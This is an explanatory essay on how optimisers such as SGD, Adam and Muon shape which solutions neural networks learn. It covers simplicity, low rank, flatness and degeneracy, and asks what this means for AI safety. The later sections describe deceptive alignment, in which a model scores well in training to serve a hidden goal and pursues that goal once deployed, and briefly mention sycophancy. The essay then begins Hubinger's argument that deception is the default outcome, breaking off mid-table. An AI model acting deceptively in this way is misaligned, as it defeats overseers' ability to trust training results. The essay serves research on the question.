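# Do the Optimiser's Inductive Biases Matter for AI Safety, and Which Properties of SGD Would We Want to Control?

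## What training data leave open and what the optimiser decides

Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Every machine learning method has some, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine how a model should behave on other inputs. In neural networks, part of the bias comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns errors on the training examples into changes to the model. AI safety researchers disagree about how much this part matters. They ask if the optimiser influences whether a system that behaves well in training keeps behaving well afterwards, and if developers could choose or adjust optimisers to make that more likely.

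In much of this debate, "SGD" (stochastic gradient descent) loosely means all gradient-based training. Strictly speaking, SGD is one optimiser among several, and the developers of the largest open language models use others.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest open models have more than a trillion. At each of many training steps, the computer runs the network on a batch, a small random sample of the training examples, and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimiser moves the weights to lower the loss, and the learning rate, written η, scales the move. Most training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a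 small fraction at every step.

SGD has the simplest rule. With w for the weights and g for the gradient on the current batch, one step is

w ← w − η g

A weight whose gradient is ten times larger moves ten times as far.

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Apart from a correction in the early steps, its rule is

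w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v cancels most differences of scale, so a weight with persistently small gradients moves at nearly the same pace as one with persistently large gradients. AdamW, the usual variant today, applies weight decay directly to the weights, outside this division.

Muon works on whole matrices instead of single weights. Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into independent directions, each with a strength, its singular value. Muon first adds a fading sum of earlier gradients (momentum) to the current one, then writes the result as G = U S Vᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and S holds the strengths. It throws S away:

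W ← W − η U Vᵀ

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, describe Muon's aim as setting every non-zero singular value of the update to 1. If the gradient is a hundred times stronger in one direction than in another, SGD moves the matrix a hundred times further in that direction, while Muon moves it equally far in both. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes Adam as adapting the step for each parameter separately and Muon as adapting it across the singular directions of the gradient matrix.

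Computing the decomposition exactly at every step would take too much computation, so Muon approximates it with Newton–Schulz iterations, a short series of matrix multiplications. Each iteration replaces every singular value s with as + bs³ + cs⁵. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives its own coefficients in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 models. After scaling the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, it runs eight iterations with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The first four raise a singular value of 0.01 to about 1.09. Two more iterations, with coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5, then settle the values at 1.

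### Which optimisers large models use in 2026

Adam was the default for years, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* still calls it the dominant optimiser for both pretraining (the long initial training on broad data) and fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards on narrower data). But several of the largest open models now use variants of Muon. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes pretraining a one-trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) with a variant called MuonClip. *GLM-5* (2026) reports training a 744-billion-parameter model with a version of Muon that handles each attention head separately (attention heads are parallel units that combine information from different places in a text). The developer Kimi (2026) announced a similar per-head Muon for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

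Dragutinović and colleagues name DeepSeek-V4 as another model trained with Muon. DeepSeek's report confirms that Muon updates most of the model's modules, but AdamW still updates the embeddings (which turn tokens into lists of numbers), the prediction head that produces the output, the normalisation weights and a few smaller parts. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) replaces AdamW for the embeddings and the prediction head with a momentum update followed by "Sinkhorn balancing", which evens out the size of the update across the rows and columns of a matrix. A "Muon-trained" model is therefore trained by two or three optimisers at once, and a theorem about any one of them covers only part of the model. Dragutinović and colleagues mention only speculation that the rest of the industry may use Muon too.

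DeepSeek says it switched for faster convergence and more stable training. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) gives an idea of the gain. With a standard ratio of training text to model size, its AdamW run reached a loss of 2.943 and its Muon run 2.895; with eight times as much text, the losses were 2.801 and 2.738. These losses measure how well a model fits text, so they don't show what else changed. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) complain that the field judges optimisers too much by speed and too little by the kind of solution they reach.

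### Two perfect fits that disagree

Two optimisers can fit the same training data and still produce models that make different predictions on new inputs. A model with two weights is enough to show this. Its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The training set is a single example with input (2, 1) and target 5. The loss is half the squared error, ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 5)², and both weights start at zero.

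Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 gives zero loss, so the perfect solutions form a line. On a new input, (1, −1), the model predicts w₁ − w₂, which equals 3w₁ − 5 along that line. Since w₁ can take any value, so can the prediction, which means the training example does not constrain it.

Gradient descent converges to one point on the line. The gradient is (2w₁ + w₂ − 5) times (2, 1), so the weights can move only along the direction (2, 1), whatever the current error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (1, 0.5) and the second to (1.5, 0.75). The error halves with each step, and the weights converge to (2, 1). This model predicts 1 on the new input.

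Sign descent reaches different weights because it uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Adam without its averaging does the same, since m = g and √v = |g| make the ratio m/√v plus or minus one. As long as the output is below 5, both weights rise in equal steps. If the learning rate shrinks during training so that the weights don't keep overshooting the target, they settle at (5/3, 5/3). The fit is again perfect, since 2 × 5/3 + 5/3 = 5, but the prediction on the new input is 0.

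Restoring Adam's averages makes no difference here. The first weight's gradient is always twice the second's, so the factor of two appears in both m and √v and cancels, ignoring the tiny ε. Muon moves along (2, 1), as gradient descent does, because a matrix with a single row has only one singular direction and Muon can only rescale the gradient. Muon's direction can differ from gradient descent's only when a matrix has several singular directions to equalise.

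Each rule's bias can be stated exactly. Of all the perfect fits, (2, 1) has the smallest sum of squared weights, and (5/3, 5/3) has the smallest maximum weight. Both measures are reasonable ways to define a "small" or "simple" solution, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

Pascanu and colleagues explain why the choice of optimiser can change the solution by contrasting convex losses with those of neural networks. On their account, when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, the optimiser affects only how quickly training reaches the minimum. A neural network's loss has many separate minima, and different optimisers take different paths and can end in different minima. The two-weight example suggests a small amendment, since its loss is convex but the two optimisers still reach different solutions because its minima form a line. The optimiser would not affect the solution if the minimum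 were unique, but a model with more freedom than its data can determine has no unique minimum.

### Where inductive bias comes from

Besides the optimiser, sources of bias include the architecture (how the network combines its weights), the initialisation (where the weights start), the training data, and any explicit penalty that developers add to the loss. Small changes to the same example show the effect of each.

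| Set-up | Final weights | Prediction for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Sign descent from zero | (5/3, 5/3) | 0 |
| Architecture: both inputs share one weight; either optimiser | (5/3, 5/3) | 0 |
| Initialisation: start at (0, 5); either optimiser | (0, 5) | −5 |
| Data: add the example (1, −1) with target 1; either optimiser | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Penalty: add a small multiple of w₁² + w₂² to the loss; either optimiser | close to (2, 1) | close to 1 |

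In the last four rows, the choice between the two optimisers does not matter. A shared weight or a second training example leaves only one perfect fit. A start at (0, 5) already fits the data, so the gradient is zero. The penalty reduces the line of minima to a single point. The optimiser affects only what the other sources leave open, and the dispute about its importance is largely about how much they leave open in a real network.

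The safety debate examined here concerns the optimiser's share, called implicit bias. This covers the update rule and its settings, such as learning rate, batch size and momentum. Weight decay is a borderline case. In plain SGD, shrinking the weights at each step is equivalent to adding a squared penalty to the loss, but in AdamW it is not, because the shrinkage is not divided by √v. In the two-weight example, a penalty inside the loss draws sign descent towards (2, 1), whereas direct shrinkage scales both weights by the same factor and leaves them on the diagonal, near (5/3, 5/3).

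The sources of inductive bias are harder to separate in large models. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a longer list of sources that also includes the curriculum (the order in which training presents its data), tokenisation (how software cuts text into units) and the set-up in which the finished model runs. Quintin, who reviewed sixteen papers on the inductive biases of SGD for the online forum LessWrong, expected many more biases to arise from interactions between architecture, data and optimiser. A claim such as "SGD favours simple solutions" may therefore be true of a whole training process without helping much to predict what would happen if a developer swapped SGD for Muon and kept everything else the same.

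### The safety question

Two networks can give the same outputs on every training example even if one behaves as its developers intend on all inputs and the other does so only on inputs that resemble the training data. Their training loss is then the same. If that loss is zero, as in the two-weight example, the gradient is zero at both networks, and without weight decay, further training on the same data will not turn the second into the first. Which one a developer gets depends on the inductive biases of the training process.

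AISI concludes that, because deployed systems always receive inputs unlike those in training, the optimiser's inductive biases rather than the training loss govern their behaviour on those inputs. The resulting failures can be fairly ordinary, such as brittle rules of thumb, leaks of private information, or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AISI's worst case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves a different goal, then pursues that goal once deployed.

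The arithmetic above proves that such a gap is possible, but it does not show how wide the gap is for a network trained on trillions of tokens, and it gives no reason to think that 1 is a better answer than 0. The views diverge on these two points: whether the choice of optimiser changes how a realistic model generalises, and whether the solution the optimiser favours is the safe one. Existing theory helps much more with the first. Quintin notes that the mathematics makes it easy to rank functions by frequency (roughly, how rapidly their output varies with the input) but very hard to rank them by anything like values or deception.

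Some researchers think the inductive biases of gradient-based training largely determine whether a capable model becomes deceptive, though they disagree about whether those biases make deception more or less likely. Others think developers should learn which optimiser choices make safe behaviour more likely, or design new optimisers for that purpose. More sceptical researchers think a model's behaviour depends mostly on its architecture and data, so replacing one standard optimiser with another would change it little.

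## How gradient descent favours simple, low-rank, flat and degenerate solutions

Arguments about optimisers and safety usually start from the claim that gradient descent tends to find solutions that are simple, low-rank, flat or degenerate. These properties often occur together in small models, but different mechanisms produce them, and a solution can have one without the others.

### Strong patterns come first

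"Simplicity bias" can mean that a network learns simple patterns before complicated ones, or that it ends training with a simple function. The best-understood case of learning simple patterns first is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row with nothing nonlinear in between. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but it learns differently. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations for how such a network learns in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, assuming two weight matrices, squared error and a very small learning rate.

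They use the singular value decomposition to split the correlations between inputs and targets into independent patterns, each with a strength s. From suitable starting weights, every pattern has its own pair of numbers: a, which carries it into the hidden layer, and b, which carries it out again. The network reproduces the pattern at strength u = ab and has learned it when u = s. In suitable units of time, gradient descent follows

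da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab)

The speed of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both start near zero, both barely move at first. They then grow exponentially at rate s until the pattern is nearly learned. When a and b are equal, the two equations combine into

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

A pattern that starts at strength u₀ reaches half its final strength after a time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). The logarithm varies slowly, so learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

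Suppose the data contain two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, and u starts at 0.001 for both. The solution gives these values:

| Time | Strong pattern (target 4) | Weak pattern (target 1) | Half the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3.998 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 4.000 | 0.749 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 4.000 | 0.994 | less than 0.001 |

At time 2 the network has learned almost all of the strong pattern and about 5% of the weak one, so the matrix it computes is almost exactly rank one. It reaches the half-way point at time 1.04 for the strong pattern and 3.45 for the weak one. The ratio of these times is 3.3 rather than 4 because of the logarithm, and it approaches 4 as the starting weights shrink. A single weight matrix trained on the same data has no rank-one stage, because each pattern follows du/dt = s − u and the same fraction of both has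 been learned at any time.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes training in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero. If ρ is the size of those weights, the network learns a pattern of strength s at time ln(1/ρ)/(2s), so it learns a pattern of strength 4 at ln(1/ρ)/8 and one of strength 1 at ln(1/ρ)/2. Between those times, the network computes a truncated decomposition that includes the strong pattern but not the weak one. This truncated solution is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but moving in some directions would lower the loss. Training stays near the saddle for a time of order ln(1/ρ), then moves to the next one comparatively quickly. These "saddle-to-saddle dynamics" produce a loss curve with long plateaus and sudden drops.

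Saxe and colleagues assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with each other. Their formula still matched simulations that started from small random weights quite well. A nonlinear tanh network trained on 32 input patterns followed similar curves, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem. Proofs for nonlinear networks are narrower. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves stepwise learning for networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. The proof requires training inputs at right angles to each other and starting weights that give each unit a different pattern of responses. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet established saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training in deeper networks.

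The effect also depends on the starting weights and the optimiser. If both patterns start at u = 0.5 instead of 0.001, the weak one is half learned before training begins and there is no rank-one stage. Dragutinović and colleagues prove that an idealised Muon learns all patterns at the same time, but Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) report in *From Parallel to Sequential* that small-batch noise can restore sequential learning.

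### When the order of learning decides the answer

The network in the table ends up learning both patterns. Its training data determine the whole matrix, so learning the strong pattern first doesn't affect the final matrix. The order matters if training stops early, or if the data determine only part of the matrix.

Matrix factorisation shows how gradient descent can favour low-rank solutions. Suppose the training data give three entries of a two-by-two matrix, with 1 in the top left corner and 2 in the top right and bottom left, and the bottom right entry is missing. If the model is a single matrix that starts at zero, the missing entry never receives a gradient and stays at 0. If the model is a product of two matrices with tiny starting weights, gradient descent grows a rank-one matrix first. The rows of a rank-one matrix are proportional to each other, so the only one that fits the three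 known entries has 4 in the missing place. The smaller the starting weights, the closer the trained model's prediction gets to 4, because the loss reaches zero before a second rank-one component has had time to grow. The data and the optimiser are the same in both cases, but the prediction changes from 0 to 4, so the low-rank preference comes from gradient descent and the factorised architecture together.

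For some data, a preference for low rank doesn't select a usable completion. If the known entries are instead 0 in the top left and 1 in the other two places, the determinant is −1 whatever the missing entry is, so every completion has rank two. The completions closest to rank one, meaning that one singular value is much larger than the other, have an enormous number in the missing place.

Weight decay gives a more lasting push towards low rank. In *Stochastic Collapse* (2023), Chen, Kunin and colleagues cite proofs of this for linear networks and extensions to deep networks trained with SGD. The two patterns above are enough to see why it happens. In plain SGD, weight decay amounts to a penalty in the loss, so for one pattern the network minimises

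½(s − ab)² + (μ/2)(a² + b²)

where μ is the strength of the decay. The cheapest way to produce a given product ab is to make a and b equal, which costs μ|ab|. The minimum is then at ab = s − μ if s is greater than μ, and at zero otherwise. With μ = 1.5, the strong pattern ends at 2.5 and the weak one disappears, so the final matrix has rank one however long training runs. An unfactorised weight with the same penalty ends at s/(1 + μ), which is 1.6 for the strong pattern and 0.4 for the weak one, and both patterns survive.

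In this calculation, every pattern weaker than μ is dispensable, whether it is noise or a rare but real regularity. The calculation doesn't carry over directly to AdamW, which handles weight decay differently. Chen and colleagues also criticise much of the work on sparsity and low rank for covering only one architecture or reporting observations without a clear mechanism.

### Flatness from finite steps

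Gradient descent takes straight steps of finite length, while the ideal path, gradient flow, turns continuously to follow the steepest downward slope. Over a short time η, gradient flow moves the weights by −η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, plus smaller terms, where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. A gradient descent step moves them by only −η∇L.

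Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a modified loss whose gradient flow would pass through the steps that gradient descent really takes. Up to terms of order η², it is

L̃ = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

Over one step, the gradient of the extra term contributes −(η²/2)H∇L, which cancels the turn that gradient descent does not make. Gradient descent therefore behaves approximately as if its loss included a penalty on steep regions, with a weight proportional to the learning rate.

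A network with one input and two weights illustrates the result. Its output is w₁w₂x, and its only training example has input 1 and target 1, so the squared-error loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights that fit the example perfectly lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is the loss's curvature in its most curved direction, and on this curve it equals 2(w₁² + w₂²).

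With g = 2(w₁w₂ − 1), the gradient is (gw₂, gw₁). Gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, as Saxe and colleagues found for their a and b. Gradient descent multiplies that difference by 1 − η²g² at every step, so moderate steps bring the weights closer in size and make the solution flatter. Starting from (2, 0), gradient flow ends at a sharpness of 8.94, while gradient descent ends at 8.65 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 7.31 with a learning rate of 0.2. Barrett and Dherin saw the same trend in simulations of a closely related two-weight model.

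They also trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and a larger one on photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), and found that stronger implicit regularisation went with flatter solutions and higher test accuracy. Changing the learning rate changes many things at once, so as a control they added the gradient penalty to the loss explicitly. This also raised test accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty itself contributes.

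But the penalty is zero at every minimum, flat or sharp, because the gradient is zero there. It therefore doesn't favour one perfect fit over another, and only affects the path training takes to reach one. Barrett and Dherin add that it can't help gradient descent escape from a local minimum.

Their derivation covers gradient descent on the full dataset. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended it to SGD. With m batches in one pass through the data and L_k for the loss on batch k, the average SGD run follows the modified loss

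L̃ = L + (η/4m) Σ ‖∇L_k‖²

This version also penalises points where the batches' gradients differ. If one batch has gradient +1 and another −1, the full gradient is zero and Barrett and Dherin's penalty vanishes, but the SGD penalty doesn't. For small batches, the penalty is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Smith and colleagues could close the gap in test accuracy between small and large learning rates by adding the penalty explicitly. Their proof requires the learning rate times the number of batches per pass to be small, which they call "an extreme approximation", since real training usually has very many batches.

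### The stability limit

A large learning rate also limits where training can settle. Near a minimum with curvature S in some direction, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is a curvature of 20, so the error shrinks smoothly at a curvature of 4, where the factor is 0.6, but grows at a curvature of 200, where the factor is −19.

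In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness while training many kinds of network on full datasets or fixed subsets. Sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered at or slightly above that value. During this second phase, the loss fluctuated but fell in the long run. When they reduced the learning rate during training, sharpness rose again to the new, higher limit.

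The effect can be large. In one image network, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 in a near-exact simulation of gradient flow. Gradient descent would have needed at least 16,622 steps to stay below the stability limit throughout, but with a learning rate of 0.16, it finished training in 329 steps. The stability limit at that learning rate is 12.5, less than a hundredth of the peak sharpness under gradient flow, so the learning rate affects which weights training finds.

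The local picture above predicts that the swings should grow until training fails. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why this doesn't usually happen. Let the weights swing by a distance x along the steepest direction, u. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

where ∇S is the direction in which sharpness increases fastest. The middle term changes sign with x, so it averages out over the swings. The last term depends on x² and always has the same sign. A step against the gradient therefore includes a small step towards lower sharpness, and larger swings make that step larger. Sharpness drops below the limit, the swings die down, and the cycle starts again.

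Averaging over the swings gives what the paper calls a central flow:

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here σ² is the average of x². Only one value of σ² stops sharpness from rising above 2/η, so it does not need to be fitted to data. In experiments on several practical networks, including a vision transformer, this equation closely predicted the smoothed path of gradient descent, while plain gradient flow drifted away from it. Barrett and Dherin's correction improved slightly on gradient flow while sharpness was below 2/η, but failed once training had reached that limit. Training at reasonable learning rates usually does reach it, so the central flow seems the better account of how full-batch gradient descent finds flat solutions, although its derivation is informal.

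The numerical rule doesn't hold exactly for SGD. As the 2021 experiments by Cohen and colleagues illustrate, sharpness under SGD doesn't always settle at a fixed value, but larger learning rates and smaller batches do steer training towards lower values. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that matrix factorisation and two-layer networks often finish well below the limit. The two-weight run with a learning rate of 0.2 also finished below its limit of 10, at 7.31.

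### Flat weights and equal functions

Flatness is a property of the weights, and many sets of weights compute the same function. In the network with output w₁w₂x, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both return every input unchanged, including inputs outside the training data. Their sharpness is 4 and about 200, respectively. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), yet a developer who cares only about behaviour has no reason to prefer either.

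Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, make this objection for networks of ReLU units. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. Rescaling of this kind can turn a flat solution into an arbitrarily sharp one that makes identical predictions. The sharp solution therefore generalises equally well, so flatness by itself can't explain good generalisation.

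The stability limit can still affect behaviour even though weights can be rescaled. A learning rate rules out a function if even the flattest weights for it are too sharp. In the earlier model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the single training input (2, 1) with target 5, suppose each weight is a product of two factors. For non-negative w₁ and w₂ that fit the data, the flattest choice of factors has a sharpness of 8w₁ + 2w₂ (with the loss defined as half the squared error). The fit with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, which predicts 1 on the new input (1, −1), therefore has a sharpness of at least 18. The fit with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 5, which predicts −5, can have a sharpness as low as 10. A learning rate of 0.125 sets the limit at 16, so training can settle on the second fit but not the first, however the factors are scaled. Flatness therefore determines which of these two predictions the model can learn, although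 nothing in the data suggests that −5 is the better answer.

Researchers have tried to repair the concept with measures of sharpness that don't change under rescaling. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) evaluates several of them on image and language models, some trained from scratch and some fine-tuned. In a number of cases, the sharper solutions did better on out-of-distribution data, which matters most for safety. Cohen and colleagues said in 2021 that they were not claiming a connection between sharpness and generalisation.

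A preference for flatness may also conflict with learning strong patterns first. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) reports that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat solutions, can amplify minor features before major ones, unlike conventional gradient descent.

### Degeneracy and the free energy

Sharpness describes only the steepest direction around a solution, while degeneracy concerns the directions in which the loss hardly rises. If a model with 50 weights has the loss 100w₁², its sharpness is 200, which is high, but the other 49 weights can change without affecting the loss. If the loss is instead w₁² + w₂² + … + w₅₀², the sharpness is only 2, but changing any weight from its value at the solution raises the loss.

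Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures degeneracy by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight with loss w², the low-loss interval has width 2√ε, so λ = ½. For w⁴ the width is proportional to the fourth root of ε, and λ = ¼. At ε = 0.0001 these widths are 0.02 and 0.2. A lower λ means that more of the surrounding weights work nearly as well. In the model with 50 weights, λ is ½ for the sharp, degenerate loss and 25 for the flat, non-degenerate one.

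The theory applies this measure to Bayesian inference, which produces a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of one trained network. It starts from a prior distribution and multiplies the probability of each set of weights by e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L the average loss per example. Around a given solution, only weights whose loss is within roughly 1/n of the local minimum keep much probability, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The region's total probability is then about e^(−nL) n^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the free energy,

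F ≈ nL + λ log n

with a natural logarithm. Regions with lower free energy have more probability, so Bayesian inference trades accuracy against degeneracy, and the amount of data sets the exchange rate.

Solution A is very degenerate (λ = 10) but slightly inaccurate, with an excess loss of 0.001 per example. Solution B is less degenerate (λ = 50) but fits as well as possible, so its excess loss is 0.

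| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 + 115 = 215 | 576 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 + 138 = 1,138 | 691 | B |

The preference switches at about 527,000 examples. Away from that point it is overwhelming. At 100,000 examples, for instance, the free energies differ by 361, which means odds of e³⁶¹ to one. If two solutions have the same loss, the more degenerate one is preferred whenever the number of examples is large. It also has the lower expected error on new data from the same source, though the theorem behind this doesn't cover data from elsewhere.

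### What SGD does on degenerate landscapes

Nobody can run exact Bayesian inference on a large network, so developers use SGD or a related optimiser. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that most results in singular learning theory are Bayesian and that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable weights, although the theory has been a useful guide in experiments on real networks. The free energy does not depend on where a training run starts or whether the run can move from one set of weights to another.

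*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* compares SGD with the Bayesian distribution in toy experiments on loss landscapes with one or two weights. In one landscape, a sharp, non-degenerate minimum lies next to a degenerate one. With a large enough learning rate, runs that started in the sharp minimum escaped at a steady rate until nearly all had reached the degenerate one, as expected from the Bayesian distribution. When both minima were degenerate but to different degrees, the Bayesian distribution still moved to the more degenerate one, but no SGD run escaped from the less degenerate one during the simulation, with or without momentum.

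The experiments with two weights used a line of zero-loss solutions containing one especially degenerate point. On some landscapes SGD zigzagged along the line until it reached that point. On others it stayed where it first met the line, although no barrier blocked its path to the degenerate point.

Batch noise explains the difference. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and the targets are pure noise around zero. Any weights with w₁ = 0 are then optimal on average, but a small batch still has a non-zero gradient, equal to a random number times (w₂, w₁). On the line w₁ = 0 this vector is (w₂, 0), so the noise pushes the weights off the line. There, the average gradient pulls w₂ towards zero, and SGD eventually reaches (0, 0), where both directions are degenerate. If the model multiplies its input by w₁²w₂ instead, the vector is (2w₁w₂, w₁²), which is zero everywhere on the line,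 so there is no noise to move the weights.

In models of this type, the noise near a solution is proportional to the Hessian, so to leading order there is none along degenerate directions. The weights can still drift along these directions through small second-order effects. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, for a broad class of symmetries, gradient noise moves the weights systematically along the degenerate direction. The loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has such a symmetry, since scaling w₁ up and w₂ down by the same factor leaves the output w₁w₂ unchanged. Each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²g², where η is the learning rate and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. If noisy targets keep g from settling at zero, this difference keeps shrinking and the weights drift towards equal size, where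 the solution is flattest.

Noise can pull training towards simpler networks even when they fit the data worse. Chen and colleagues study invariant sets, which are regions of weight space that SGD cannot leave once inside. If a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero as ReLU does, it receives no gradient and its weights stay at zero. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical. In both cases, the network behaves as if it had one fewer unit.

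SGD is drawn into such a set when the noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from it. Imagine that each step multiplies a small weight by either 1.7 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.1, which suggests growth. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.85, so almost every run shrinks towards zero. In one dimension, with the invariant set at zero, the condition for attraction is

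L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L″ is the curvature of the loss and D measures the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If L″(0) = −1, the loss would fall if the weight grew. A noise curvature D″(0) of 1 is too weak to prevent that. Tripling the learning rate raises it to 3, and the weight collapses to zero. SGD can therefore end at a saddle point or even a local maximum of the training loss.

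Chen and colleagues report that units in trained deep networks do vanish or become redundant in this way. The free energy favours regions with many good weights, whereas stochastic collapse depends on noise that shrinks as training approaches a simpler network. Both lead to degenerate solutions, but only collapse depends directly on the learning rate and batch size. Collapse can also happen when the simpler network loses so much accuracy that Bayesian inference, given more data, would favour a more accurate one.

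Some researchers have looked for conditions under which SGD and Bayesian inference do agree. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, observed that late in training the weights wander more slowly than an ordinary random walk. They model this as diffusion through a porous material, where dead ends slow the movement. In a region where λ is roughly constant, they derive a long-run distribution of the form

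p(w) ∝ e^(−γL(w)/D)

where γ is a constant and D, the effective speed of diffusion, depends on λ. Bayesian inference has n in place of γ/D, so within such a region SGD's distribution is a version of the Bayesian one at a different temperature, meaning that it is more or less concentrated on the lowest losses. Across regions, what SGD can reach also affects the result. The derivation assumes large batches, and in the 2026 conference version Hennick and De Baerdemacker restrict the claim to plain SGD and to cases where a steady state exists.

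Other theoretical work uses Langevin diffusion, which adds random noise of constant strength to gradient flow. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) relates the quantities of singular learning theory to the time this process takes to move from one minimum to another, which the free energy leaves out. Unlike the noise in Langevin diffusion, however, SGD's noise varies from place to place and can vanish exactly where the landscape is most degenerate. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies how degeneracy affects SGD and similar processes when the learning rate is very small, but leaves open whether the approach also works for weights that only almost minimise the loss.

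That case is important for language models. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* points out that developers do not typically train them to convergence and that the critical points of large networks tend to be saddles, not minima. Weight decay is a further complication because it removes some of the degeneracy. With even a small penalty on w₁² + w₂², the points on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 are no longer equally good solutions. The penalty favours (1, 1) over (10, 0.1), whether or not the noise alone would have moved the weights to (1, 1).

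## The view that these preferences decide whether a model becomes deceptive

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger makes the fullest argument that inductive bias decides whether a capable model becomes deceptive in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He concludes that deception is the default outcome of machine learning.

Hubinger is concerned with deceptive alignment, which is narrower than dishonesty. A language model that repeats a common programming mistake, although it could write the correct code, is dishonest in a loose sense. A deceptively aligned model performs well in training for the sake of a different goal, so we can't use the training score to distinguish it from a model with the intended goal.

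Hubinger therefore treats deception as an ordinary question of inductive bias. He borrows an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, so it could use either colour or shape to classify the training data perfectly. When the colours are swapped, the network reliably classifies by colour, although nothing in the data favoured colour over shape.

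### Three models with the same training score

The argument assumes training so demanding that a model must fully understand what its developers want to do well. In one experiment with the video game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin exposes the mistake. Hubinger imagines developers repeatedly finding and correcting such mistakes, a process called adversarial training, until none are left. Three kinds of model could then score perfectly. He explains them with an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible perfectly for different reasons.

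| Kind of model | Its goal | Why it scores well | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The developers' objective itself | It already has the right goal | Jesus, who shares God's values |
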